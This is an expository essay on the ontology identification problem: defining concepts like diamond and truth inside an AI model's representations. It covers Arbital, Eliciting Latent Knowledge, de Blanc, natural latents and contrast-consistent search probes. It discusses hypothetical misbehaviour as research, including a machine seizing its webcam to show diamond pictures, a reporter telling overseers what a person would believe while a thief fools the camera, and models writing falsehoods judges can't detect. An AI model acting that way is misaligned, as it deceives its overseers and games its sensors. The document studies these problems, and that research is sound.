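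The AI then has to use the same candidate for the rest of the conversation. Suppose it tells an engineer that momentum is mass times velocity, using relativistic mass, and later says that the clay's mass is still 1 kg at 0.6 times the speed of light (c), using rest mass. Each answer is correct for the candidate it uses, but if she combines them, she will get a momentum of 0.6 kg·c instead of 0.75 kg·c, which is 20 percent too low.

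Asking which quantity the engineer means works for mass because she can choose either one and get what she needs. Asking works much less well for moral words. If an official asks whether it would be wrong to punish an innocent man to prevent a riot, asking which sense of "wrong" he has in mind won't help him. He wants to know what to do, and he may not have any sense in mind that settles it. The AI can tell him that punishing the man might prevent more suffering, that it would break a rule nearly everyone relies on, and that people who agree about both facts still disagree about whether it would be wrong.

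## Diamond in the model of an AI that knows more physics than its makers

Physicists could work out what Newton's word "mass" corresponds to in Einstein's theory because they understood both theories. If an AI discovered better physics than ours by itself, perhaps nobody would understand both the old theory and the new one. Its makers would have defined their words in terms of the old physics, and the AI would have to find what those words refer to in the new physics.

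AI safety researchers call this the ontology identification problem, where an ontology is an account of what kinds of things exist. The article *Ontology identification problem*, on the explanatory website Arbital, introduces it with an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. The amount of diamond seems easy to define as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to (sharing electrons with) four other carbon atoms. The machine has unlimited computing power, so it can't fail by being too slow.

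The definition could still fall short in two ways. We may not know what diamond is ultimately made of, since carbon nuclei contain protons, protons contain quarks, and quarks may contain something else. Or we may know exactly what diamond is but not how the machine's model represents it. Both problems matter for answering questions as well as for pursuing goals, since a machine that can't find diamond in its model can't tell a jeweller whether her stone is a diamond.

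### Programs with no labels inside

Arbital's first hypothetical machine is AIXI-tl, a variant of AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent that nobody could build. AIXI-tl considers every program below a certain length and running time that could be producing its sensor signals, and relies most on the programs that have predicted those signals best.

Suppose the AI's only sensor is a webcam. We know that each program's output is a prediction of what the webcam will send next, but we don't know what anything else in the program means. One program might track every atom in the room. Another might simulate a distant universe whose inhabitants have a reason to guess the webcam's next signal. To get the amount of diamond out of that program, we would have to find the inhabitants, decode their thoughts and hope that they had worked out how much diamond there is in our universe. No general rule for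 finding the amount of diamond would work for both programs, let alone all the others.

In Lewis's terms, the only O-terms that apply to every program are those for the machine's inputs and outputs. We can use them to describe how a diamond looks on camera, but a picture of a diamond fits that description equally well. Arbital points out that a machine whose goal was defined this way would take control of its webcam and show it pictures of diamonds.

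### The giant atomic computer

We can give the machine more O-terms by restricting what it can model. Designers who know about atoms but not about nuclei or quantum physics could build AIXI-atomic, which can model only universes made of classical atoms. Its model represents each carbon atom as the label 6 followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. The machine can then find diamond by counting the 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s.

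But our universe isn't made of classical atoms. When AIXI-atomic observes the results of quantum experiments, none of its hypotheses describes what is happening. The simplest hypothesis that fits its observations is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows. This seems absurd to us, but AIXI-atomic has no better explanation because its designers limited its hypotheses to universes of classical atoms.

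According to this hypothesis, the jeweller's stone is a pattern in the computer's memory and contains no objects labelled 6. If she asks whether it is diamond, the AI will answer no, as it would for every other stone on Earth. It could still predict correctly how each stone sparkles, burns and scratches glass. If its goal is to make diamond, it will try to affect the universe outside the simulation, but according to Arbital it is unclear what the AI would then do.

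Allowing the machine to believe in quantum physics isn't enough to fix this. Suppose it gives quantum universes their proper probability but still counts only basic objects labelled 6. The count is then zero in every quantum universe, whatever the machine does, so it makes the same choices as it would if it thought those universes were impossible.

### Whatever plays carbon's part

In Jackson's terms, the designers put carbon on the short list of basic ingredients when it belonged on the long list of things to find. A definition by role avoids this mistake because it doesn't require carbon to be basic. Arbital suggests one that would suit nuclear physics. We look for a thing made of six small things of one sort near six of a second sort and six of a third. It shares some of the first sort with four similar things arranged around it in a tetrahedron. The three sorts are electrons, protons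 and neutrons, but the description doesn't use those names. We could repeat the search whenever the model changed, provided we could still find "made of", "near" and "shares" in it. In quantum physics an electron has no exact position, so we would also have to accept a near-realization.

A definition by role might even work for AIXI-atomic. In the simulated world, certain patterns in the computer's memory do everything we expect of carbon, including forming the jeweller's stone. These patterns fill carbon's role, but the basic carbon atoms outside the simulation may fill it too. We can choose between them by adding the clause Jackson used for water, which requires the stuff to be what we have mostly been acquainted with. The machine would then tell the jeweller that her stone is diamond, despite its strange beliefs about what the stone is made of.

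According to Arbital, the problem is likely to arise long before an AI discovers new physics, because an AI may find a more efficient way to represent what it already knows. For example, a practical system might represent the gems in a jeweller's shop by cut and price when predicting sales, and by their atoms only when predicting how they burn. A search for atoms with four neighbours would fail whenever the system was representing gems by cut and price.

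A commenter on the article thought the example itself creates the difficulty by tempting us to write the definition directly in terms of one model. If a system learned what "programmer" means from experience, it could presumably relearn the word the same way after its physics changed. This is a good objection to labels like 6. People kept using "water" correctly when they learned about molecules, without anyone having to redefine it for them. But the objection assumes that the system learned the right meaning the first time, and a system that learns "diamond" from a camera may learn something else.

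### Silicon, germanium and inner tubes

Suppose an AI's model contains many unlabelled kinds of atom, and we have already found "bonded" in it. We define carbon as the kind whose atoms form a crystal in which each is bonded to four others of its own kind. Carbon fits, but so do silicon and germanium, whose crystals have the same arrangement as diamond. Because several kinds match, Lewis's rule implies that "carbon" refers to nothing.

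More platitudes break the tie:

| Platitude | Carbon | Silicon | Germanium | Old words it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each atom in the crystal is bonded to four of its own kind | Yes | Yes | Yes | "atom", "bonded", "four" |
| The crystal scratches almost everything else | Yes | No | No | "scratches" |
| The crystal can be clear | Yes | No | No | "clear" |
| It turns into a gas when it burns | Yes | No | No | "burns", "gas" |
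| It also comes in a soft black form, found in pencils | Yes | No | No | "soft", "black", "pencil" |
| Its atoms are the lightest of those that fit the first row | Yes | No | No | "lighter than" |

Any of the last five rows would be enough if we have matched its old words correctly. Silicon and germanium block visible light but let much infrared through, and manufacturers make thermal camera lenses out of germanium. If the AI observes the world through such a camera and we have matched "clear" to whatever is transparent to the camera, the row that uses "clear" won't exclude germanium. We might also match "lighter than" to one of the relations from Winnie's proof that reverse for atoms, and the AI would then identify germanium as carbon. It is safer to use several rows that depend on different old words.

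The first row also depends heavily on "bonded". If we replaced that word with a variable too, the description would fit anything related in some way to four others of its kind. That includes the squares in the middle of a chessboard, because each shares an edge with four others.

Even after we have found carbon, defining diamond as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms is too loose. About a quarter of the carbon atoms in butyl rubber, which is used for inner tubes, fit that definition. An AI that applied it literally would identify the rubber as partly diamond, and one designed to maximize diamond might make rubber. The definition seemed exact because we were thinking about crystals when we read it. We can exclude rubber by requiring that the four neighbours also have four carbon neighbours each, and so on for a long way in every direction.

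### Does carbon-14 count?

Nearly all carbon nuclei have six protons and six neutrons, but those of carbon-14 have two extra neutrons. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, so it could form a crystal just like diamond. The crystal would be heavier and radioactive, and in about 5,700 years half its atoms would turn into nitrogen.

Designers who knew nothing about neutrons couldn't have said whether such a crystal was diamond. In Papineau's terms, "all carbon atoms weigh the same" was at most a platitude that might or might not belong to the definition. Carbon-14 counts as carbon if we define carbon by how it bonds, but not if we require six neutrons, as in the description of the small things. The stricter definition also excludes the roughly 1 percent of natural carbon that is carbon-13, which has seven neutrons. An atom then counts as diamond only if it and its four neighbours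 all have six neutrons. The chance of this is about 0.989⁵, or 95 percent, so about one atom in twenty in an ordinary diamond would fail.

That is a reason to reject the strict rule, but it doesn't settle whether carbon-14 counts. Arbital compares this question with whether a chimpanzee is a person in the morally relevant sense. We could know everything about a chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide how much to care about the animal. Similarly, a machine whose goal is to make diamond could know everything about carbon-14 and still need to know what its makers wanted diamond for.

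The machine could ask its programmers, but it would first have to find them in its model. If it defined "programmer" as something made of basic carbon atoms, it would conclude that it had no programmers. An AI that answers questions has an easier task, because it can describe the crystal instead of classifying it. It could tell a jeweller that the stone has the structure and sparkle of diamond, but is made of a radioactive form of carbon and is unsafe to wear.

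### The diamond in the vault

The problem so far has been to define diamond, but Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, assume that everyone knows what a diamond is and ask whether one is still in its vault. In their example, an AI operates the vault's locks and other devices. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any plan. The owners use these forecasts to choose a plan that seems to keep the diamond safe, but some plans let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera.

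The predictor must in some sense represent the theft, or it couldn't have forecast the picture. The owners therefore train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal activity. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answers.

The report describes two reporters that could result. The *direct translator* finds whatever in the predictor's model corresponds to the diamond and reports where it is. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the plan, and reports that. Let D(w) be the direct translator's answer in situation w and H(w) the human simulator's. In every training case,

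D(w) = H(w)

because people labelled only cases in which they could tell what had happened. A table of the possible cases shows what is missing:

| | A person would think the diamond is there | A person would think it is gone |
|---|---|---|
| **The diamond is there** | In the training set | Not in the training set |
| **The diamond is gone** | Not in the training set | In the training set |

More examples of the same kind won't help, since they all fall into the same two categories. Labeling mistakes make the problem worse, because if a clever fake fools the labelers, the human simulator gives the same wrong answer they do and scores higher than the direct translator.

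Christiano and colleagues argue that we can't rely on training to favour the direct translator because it is simpler. Relying on that would resemble Lewis's hope that words refer to the more natural property. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people think, but that model stays the same size however advanced the predictor is. The direct translator has to connect our concepts to the predictor's, which could take more steps as the predictor's concepts become less like ours. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a later announcement about the same problem, warns that if we search for any mapping from the AI's model to ours, we may get the human simulator.

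### Platitudes about things nobody sees

Lewis's method suggests looking for something people commonly say about diamonds that isn't true of how a room looks. There are many such platitudes. For example, a diamond stays where it is when the lights go out, putting a picture in front of a camera doesn't move anything behind it, and people are sometimes wrong about what is in a room.

To use them, we can treat the two reporters like the latch and the lamp on the vending machine. If we change only the camera in the AI's model, only H changes. If we instead hold the camera's picture fixed and remove the diamond, only D changes. We need to have found "camera" in the model to do this, but we don't need to catch a real thief.

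Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives an honourable mention to a related strategy, which compares two worlds where the camera shows the same thing but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator must give the same answer in both, so the strategy rewards reporters that are sensitive to what is actually happening. This excludes H, but not a reporter that tracks whether anyone has tampered with the camera. That reporter would also distinguish the two worlds, and it would give the wrong answer if someone hacked the camera and then failed to steal the diamond.

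Christiano and colleagues think we most want to know why things look as they do. If a chair looks the same as it did a minute ago, the usual reason is that nothing has happened to it. If someone swapped it for an identical chair, the AI shouldn't give that reason, even if its physics contains only fields, not chairs. This platitude about causes applies to the diamond too. The camera shows a diamond today because the diamond it showed yesterday is still there.

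They apply the same test to a word from a mistaken theory. Suppose people blame influenza on miasma, or bad air, and the AI knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party in the way people attribute to miasma, the AI should say that miasma was present. It should say that miasma was absent if a poisoner made the guests ill in the same pattern. The report acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy here. Saying that miasma was present also carries the risk we saw with phlogiston, since the host might buy perfume to ward off bad air when she needs to keep sick people away from her guests.

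Another test looks for patterns in the reporter's answers. In the report's example, some harmless-looking feature of a plan makes tampering 49 percent likely. The chance that the vault stops the thief is only 1 percent. People don't know what the feature does, so when the camera shows a safe diamond, they think tampering and a successful defence about equally likely. The two reporters then assign these probabilities to plans with that feature:

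| | Tampering | Diamond safe | Are the two independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct translator** | 49% | 1% | Yes |
| **Human simulator** | 25% | 25% | No, they hardly ever occur together |

The human simulator rarely reports both explanations together, because either is enough to account for the picture. If the explanations were independent, both would be true in about 6 percent of cases, but the simulator reports both in fewer than 1 percent. This pattern might suggest that the answers came from a person's reasoning rather than from the vault. But a bad reporter could learn to adjust its answers until the pattern disappeared, and according to the report, such checks probably wouldn't be enough by themselves.

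One of the report's more hopeful ideas is very close to Lewis's method. If the predictor's model contains only quarks, we can describe diamond as a configuration of quarks that is rare, occurs in the Earth's mantle, and is hard and sparkly, and then search for whatever fits. A few facts may be enough to pick out diamond, so we can use the other things we know about it as a test. If the configuration we found also burns and cuts glass, we have good evidence that the search succeeded. The human simulator lacks this advantage because it has to contain everything people believe about diamonds from the start. The main difficulty is describing the range of candidates simply enough that the search doesn't become more complicated than simulating a person.

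### De Blanc's map between two models

The definitions so far all began with things people say. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) begins instead with a complete old model that the designers understand. The agent's goal is defined on the states of that model. The agent then adopts a new model with different states, and the problem is to translate the goal into terms of those states.

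His models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent's sensors report something that depends on the state. A table Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state after action x, and a table A describes what the sensors report in each state. We mark the old model's tables with 0 and the new model's with 1. Both models have the same possible actions and sensor reports.

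De Blanc looks for a map φ that converts each new state into probabilities over old states, and a second map, written φ⁻¹, that goes the other way. (It need not be an exact inverse.) If U gives the value of each old state, the value of a new state s is the average of U over the old states that φ assigns to it:

U₁(s) = U(φ(s))

A good map lets each model stand in for the other. If we translate a new state into the old model, let the old model predict the effect of an action and translate the result back, we should get what the new model predicts. The models should also agree about the sensors. De Blanc adds up the failures and chooses the maps that make the total as small as possible:

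Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. He ran a simple search ten times from random starting points, and the best map matched the new ends with the old ends. It matched the new second position with the old second and the new fourth with the old third, and split the new third almost equally between the old second and third. The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as we would expect.

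In Lewis's terms, the old model is the theory, its states are the T-terms, and the actions and sensor reports are the O-terms. The O-terms also prevent the map from swapping left and right, as the tomatoes did for red and yellow. De Blanc adds a way to measure how near a near-realization is. But the measure gives every kind of prediction a fixed weight, so it doesn't reflect which platitudes people care about most.

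The probabilities of one half in the middle of the corridor can also mislead. Suppose the agent is standing in the middle of the new corridor, and someone asks whether it is in the second position of the old one. The agent knows exactly where it is, but the map gives a probability of about one half because the old term is unclear there. This could be mistaken for uncertainty about the agent's location. An AI that used such a map should tell us whether it is unsure of the facts or the word is unclear, because a report that a stone is "50 percent likely to be diamond" could describe either a stone nobody has tested or a thoroughly tested crystal of carbon-14.

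De Blanc called his method ad hoc and meant it to start a discussion. It works only for finite models that share the same sensors and actions, and the search is impractical for large ones. It also needs a complete old model written by people, which nobody has for diamonds, let alone for everything we might ask about.

### Variables that any good model must contain

De Blanc's method finds a map between two models we already have. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove conditions under which a translation must exist, even if we have never seen the other model. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent uses a latent variable, a quantity in its model that it doesn't observe, to explain what the parts have in common. Alice wants to know whether Bob's variable will always determine hers, whatever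 variable he uses.

The answer depends on two conditions. A variable Λ satisfies *mediation* if X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

It satisfies *redundancy* if we can work it out from either part alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. An example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. We can estimate the temperature from any reasonably large region of the gas, and once we know it, the details of one region give us almost no information about a distant one.

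Wentworth and Lorell first prove that any variable satisfying mediation determines any variable satisfying redundancy, because the first must contain everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, and the second is something they have in common. So if both agents' variables satisfy mediation, Alice can be certain of a translation when hers is a natural latent. She can't be certain otherwise, because Bob's variable might be X₁ or X₂ itself, and hers would have to be recoverable from either.

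The result also holds approximately. Suppose we flip a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, note which side came up more often, and then repeat this with the same coin. The two batches usually have the same majority side, so that side is nearly redundant. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority side of the first, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side.

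For diamond, let X₁ and X₂ be two pieces from distant parts of the jeweller's stone, described by their hardness and how they bend light. Either piece is enough to identify the material. If an AI makes the same predictions about the pieces as we do, and its variables account for everything the pieces have in common, those variables must determine what the stone is made of. This holds whether the AI represents matter as atoms, fields or something we have never imagined.

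The theorem establishes only that the material is represented somewhere in the AI's variables. We still need Lewis's platitudes, the things people say about diamonds, to tell which value of the variable is diamond and which is silicon. The theorem also doesn't give us a way to compute the translation, which could be very complicated. But it may let us rely less on Lewis's naturalness, because we can check redundancy from predictions alone.

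The theorem also requires that X₁ and X₂ have a natural latent, which many pairs of observations lack, and that people and the AI agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. These are the O-terms again, and a bad choice of them can be worse than none. Suppose that in the vault, X₁ and X₂ are the first and second halves of a video in which the picture never changes. Each half shows that the room looks as if it contains a diamond, so the theorem guarantees that we can translate this appearance. It doesn't guarantee that we can translate the diamond itself, because once tampering is possible, neither half determines whether the diamond is there. A better choice would be the weight on the pedestal for X₁ and the way the object on it scatters light for X₂, provided that the AI can't tamper with those measurements too.

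## Truth in a language model

The owners of the vault wouldn't need a definition of diamond if they could find a feature for truth. They could give the AI the sentence "the diamond is in the vault" and check whether the feature marked it as true. A language model is a good place to look for such a feature, because it already processes sentences. We also can't assume that what it writes is true. A model trained on human writing may repeat a common misconception, and one trained to please human judges may write falsehoods that the judges can't detect.

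In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) searched six models for a truth feature using what amounts to a definition by role. They specified only how the truth of a sentence relates to the truth of its opposite, not which sentences were true.

### Contrast-consistent search

The method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts with a list of yes-or-no questions. It turns each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two texts, x⁺ ending with "Yes" and x⁻ ending with "No". One text must be true and the other false. The method then runs the language model on each text and records the model's activity at the last word as a long list of numbers.

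The activity for the two texts differs partly because one is true and partly because one ends with "Yes". To remove the effect of the endings, the method averages the activity over all the "Yes" texts and subtracts this average from the activity for each one. It then does the same for the "No" texts.

Next it needs a probe, which is a simple rule for computing a feature from the activity. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a value p between 0 and 1. We hope that p is the probability that the text is true. The search adjusts the weights to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. The loss for each pair is the sum of two terms:

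consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always answering 0.5, so the confidence term penalizes a pair unless at least one of its probabilities is close to 0. The confidence term wouldn't work by itself either, because a probe could satisfy it by calling every text false. Here are the terms for four possible outputs:

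| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To answer a question, the method averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), and a result above 0.5 should mean "yes". But a probe that gives 1 to every falsehood and 0 to every truth also has a loss of zero, so truth and falsity can be swapped, as red and yellow could. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better score. They also pointed out that sentences containing "and" could show which is which, because such a sentence is true only if both halves are true, while one false half makes it false, as in "Cats are mammals and Paris is in Spain".

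They tested CCS on ten datasets, converted into questions with two possible answers. Some asked whether a film or product review was favourable, and others asked about the topic of a text, the right ending for a story or whether one sentence follows from another. Guessing would get about 50 percent right. The table compares CCS with asking the model directly (after correcting any bias towards one answer) and with a probe that learned from the correct answers:

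| Model | Asking the model | CCS | Probe given correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| **Average without T0** | **67.2%** | **71.2%** | **83.7%** |

The average leaves out T0 because its training had included nine of the ten datasets.

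Without using any correct answers, CCS was on average 4 points more accurate than asking the model directly, and its accuracy varied about half as much with the wording of the question. The feature also didn't seem specific to one subject, since a probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8 percent accuracy across datasets.

In another test, the researchers put several wrongly answered questions before each new one. UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS was still 83.8 percent accurate. Correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so the unusual format may have caused the drop, and the result may not show that the model knew the right answers when it gave wrong ones.

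Another result suggests that the two conditions contributed little. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique, finds the direction along which the pairs differ most and ignores consistency and confidence. It averaged 70.1 percent, only about a point below CCS.

### A definition with two platitudes

In 2023 Kaarel Hänni, writing for a team that included June Ku, described CCS as a case of Ramsification, which he had learned about from a talk by Ku. On his reading, "true" is the only T-term, and its definition consists of two platitudes:

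- The truth value of a sentence is 1 minus the truth value of its opposite.
- Either a sentence or its opposite has a truth value close to 1.

The old words include "sentence", "opposite" and the numbers. This is an inward search because the candidates are features of the model. It also allows near-realizations, because the loss measures how far each candidate is from satisfying the platitudes and the search accepts the closest one.

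Hänni generalized this into a method. We list one or more concepts and write down the relations they should satisfy. We then choose a set of features to search, turn each relation into a penalty for violating it, and look for the features with the smallest total penalty. A labelled example, such as "2 + 2 = 4 is true", counts as one more relation. If a few relations are enough to pick out a feature, Hänni takes this as a sign that the concept is natural for the model. Needing thousands of labels would be much weaker evidence.

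He expected that some convoluted candidate would always satisfy the relations, as grue fits our examples of green. To rule such candidates out, he proposed considering only features that the model has learned because they are useful to it. This is like Lewis's preference for natural properties, except that training determines which features count as natural. But nobody had a complete list of such features. In practice, CCS searches every weighted sum of the activity in one layer, and most of these sums may play no part in the model's computation.

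The recipe can also be applied to concepts other than truth. In a model that predicts physical systems, we could look for quantities that stay constant over time but differ from one situation to another, and see whether they include energy and momentum. In a program that plays a game, we could look for a value that always equals the highest value among the available moves. Finding one would be evidence that the program plans ahead. When Hänni wrote, his team hadn't yet run the new experiments he proposed.

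His most instructive example is utility, a measure of how much an agent wants something. If a lottery gives prize A with probability q and otherwise prize B, its utility should be:

U(lottery) = q × U(A) + (1 − q) × U(B)

Suppose the prizes are a 6 kg pumpkin and a 2 kg melon, with an even chance of each. The expected weight of the prize is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 kg, so expected weight satisfies the equation. Expected price and the expected number of seeds satisfy it too. Hänni warned that the expectation of any quantity will satisfy these relations. A search might therefore return weight, and we would conclude that the AI wants heavy things.

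He suggested putting the model in situations that make its preferences more prominent. We could also add the behavioural platitude that agents tend to choose the lottery with the higher utility. This would exclude weight unless the AI reliably chose the heavier prize. The equation leaves out this platitude, which is the kind Lewis relied on for desire.

### Any yes-or-no property will do

The two platitudes about truth have the same weakness. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that every yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies both platitudes perfectly.

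Let h(q) be 1 if question q has the property and 0 if it doesn't. We then assign these values to the two texts made from q:

p(x⁺) = h(q)

p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

For example, let the property be mentioning cats, and let the question be "Are cats fish?" The question mentions cats, so h(q) = 1. The "Yes" text gets 1 and the "No" text gets 0, and the two terms are:

consistency = [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0

confidence = min{1, 0}² = 0

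The loss is zero, the best possible score, and the answer is that cats are fish. "Is Paris in France?" doesn't mention cats, so its "Yes" text gets 0 and its "No" text gets 1. Both terms of the loss are zero again, and the answer is that Paris is not in France.

The proof works because each platitude relates a sentence only to its own opposite. The platitudes don't connect the answer about cats with the answer about Paris, so we can choose each answer freely. A thousand questions have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, and each is a perfect realization, so "true" would name nothing under Lewis's rule.

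A second theorem covers probes with imperfect scores. It shows that we can change any probe's answers to whatever we like without changing its loss, once we correct a slight bias towards low probabilities in the confidence term.

Neither theorem shows that CCS will find a wrong property. A weighted sum of the model's activity can't produce every possible set of answers, and training may be more likely to reach some than others. CCS also did much better than chance. The theorems imply only that if CCS finds truth, it does so because truth happens to be prominent in the model's activity, not because the definition singles it out.

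### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by making something else more prominent. They used three models: T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, and Chinchilla, a larger model with 70 billion parameters. They ran each search 50 times from different random starting points.

One experiment tested whether CCS could classify film reviews given to Chinchilla as positive or negative. The researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, no better than guessing. In many runs, it instead found a feature that distinguished banana prompts from shed prompts with 100 percent accuracy.

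Adding "Banana" to a dataset is artificial, so the researchers also tried a more realistic distraction. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews and gave her opinion, chosen at random, of each one. The searches found a feature that matched Alice's opinion and not the review. The instruction-following version of T5 was less affected, but it showed the same pattern when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

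In the subtlest version, the prompt didn't include Alice's opinion about the text. It explained that she dislikes capitalism and gives a wrong answer whenever a text is about a company. For texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave the answer Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. The PCA search mostly avoided this mistake.

Probes trained on correct answers worked well in these experiments, so the model's activity still contained the information about the reviews, and the searches had found something else.

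The Alice experiments also illustrate a worry about better methods. Representing what various people believe, including political groups, famous individuals and followers of different superstitions, would help a model predict text from the internet. A person's beliefs are roughly consistent, so they satisfy roughly the same logical relations as the truth. Requiring more relations might rule out bananas, but Farquhar and colleagues expect that it would not rule out the beliefs of simulated characters. One such character is the human observer whose opinion the bad reporter in the vault passed on.

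Burns had hoped that a model would contain only a few features of this kind, so that we could list them and identify the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues think there would be too many. They also acknowledge a simpler explanation for the result with Alice's stated opinions, which is that the feature might encode only whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the text matches the one in Alice's opinion. Their experiments therefore show that the searches can miss the truth, but not that the searches found a representation of Alice's mind.

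### Which rivals more logic excludes

Hänni had already suggested adding platitudes that connect different sentences. One is modus ponens, the rule that if A is true and "if A then B" is true, then B is true. Others come from probability theory, such as the rule that the probability of "A or B" equals the probability of A plus the probability of B, minus the probability of both.

These rules exclude a lot. Suppose we ask whether A, B and "A and B" are true. CCS treats the three as unrelated, so it allows 2³ = 8 sets of answers. The rule for "and" allows only four, because the answers about A and B determine the answer about "A and B". Labelling prompts by a random word at the end would soon violate this rule. So would labelling them by whether they mention cats, because "cats are fish and Paris is in France" would be labelled true even though "Paris is in France" would be labelled false.

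But the four remaining sets correspond to the four possible combinations of truth values for A and B. In general, if n statements are independent of one another, logic allows all 2ⁿ combinations, however many compound sentences we add. We can use logic to rule out inconsistent combinations, but not to find which consistent one is correct. For that we need some sentences whose truth values we already know, just as we needed tomatoes to identify red.

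Restricting the search to features that the model has learned excludes different rivals than logic does. It excludes most of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets of answers, because they are random patterns that would be useless to any model. But it would not have excluded the banana feature or Alice's opinion, which were both present in Chinchilla's activity. The two remedies work better together. Logic rules out the banana feature, and the restriction rules out most of the consistent stories that nobody believes or tells, but neither rules out the consistent beliefs of actual people.

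### Four standards for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards that a feature should meet before we treat it as a model's beliefs. Each is a matter of degree. Herrmann and Levinstein chose these standards partly because they are useful to us, so they don't present the list as a complete philosophical account of belief.

*Accuracy* requires the feature to be right about things the model should know. This is a principle of charity like the one in Ku's criteria, and it excludes the banana feature and Alice's random opinions. But we can test accuracy only on settled questions, where true sentences also tend to have many other properties, such as being believed by most Westerners or accepted by scientists. We can't use "humans have free will" as a test, though it is the kind of sentence we might most want to ask about.

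An earlier study by Herrmann and Levinstein found an example of a property that happened to correlate with truth. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", with no negations. On one set of common facts, the probes were more than 80 percent accurate. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent.

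*Coherence* requires the feature to respect logic and to have the same value when a sentence is rephrased. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same value as "the dog is to the left of the cup". This excludes a feature that detects only whether the names in a sentence belong together, since it would give a sentence about "Paris" and "France" the same value with or without "not". Coherence doesn't exclude a feature that tracks what is true in some other possible world.

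*Uniformity* requires the same rule for reading the feature to work on every subject. It excludes a feature that works for cities but not for numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model might track truth piecemeal. Such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but we couldn't read its beliefs about new subjects from a feature we had tested only on old ones.

*Use* requires the model to rely on the feature to determine what it writes. We applied the same test to the lamp on the vending machine. Suppose a user who is going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. We alter the model's activity so that the feature marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the feature. The test should also exclude features that track Alice's beliefs, because her beliefs should affect what the model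 writes for Alice but not its advice to somebody else.

Use is the hardest standard to check, because we would need to know the model's goal. Accurate beliefs help a model whether its goal is to inform us or to deceive us, but its answers will differ between the two cases.

| Standard | A rival it excludes | A rival it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the prompt ends with "Banana" | What most people believe |
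| Coherence | Whether the names in a sentence belong together | What is true in another possible world |
| Uniformity | A feature that works only for cities | What most people believe |
| Use | A by-product that the model never relies on | What the writers of its training text believed |

Together the four exclude far more than the two platitudes of CCS do. But what a well-informed person would say is a serious rival to truth, and it might meet all four. It agrees with the truth on every question we can mark, it is fairly coherent and covers all subjects, and representing it would clearly help a model predict human writing. Adding questions that most people get wrong would let us exclude popular opinion, but we can't exclude expert opinion this way because we rely on experts to mark the questions.

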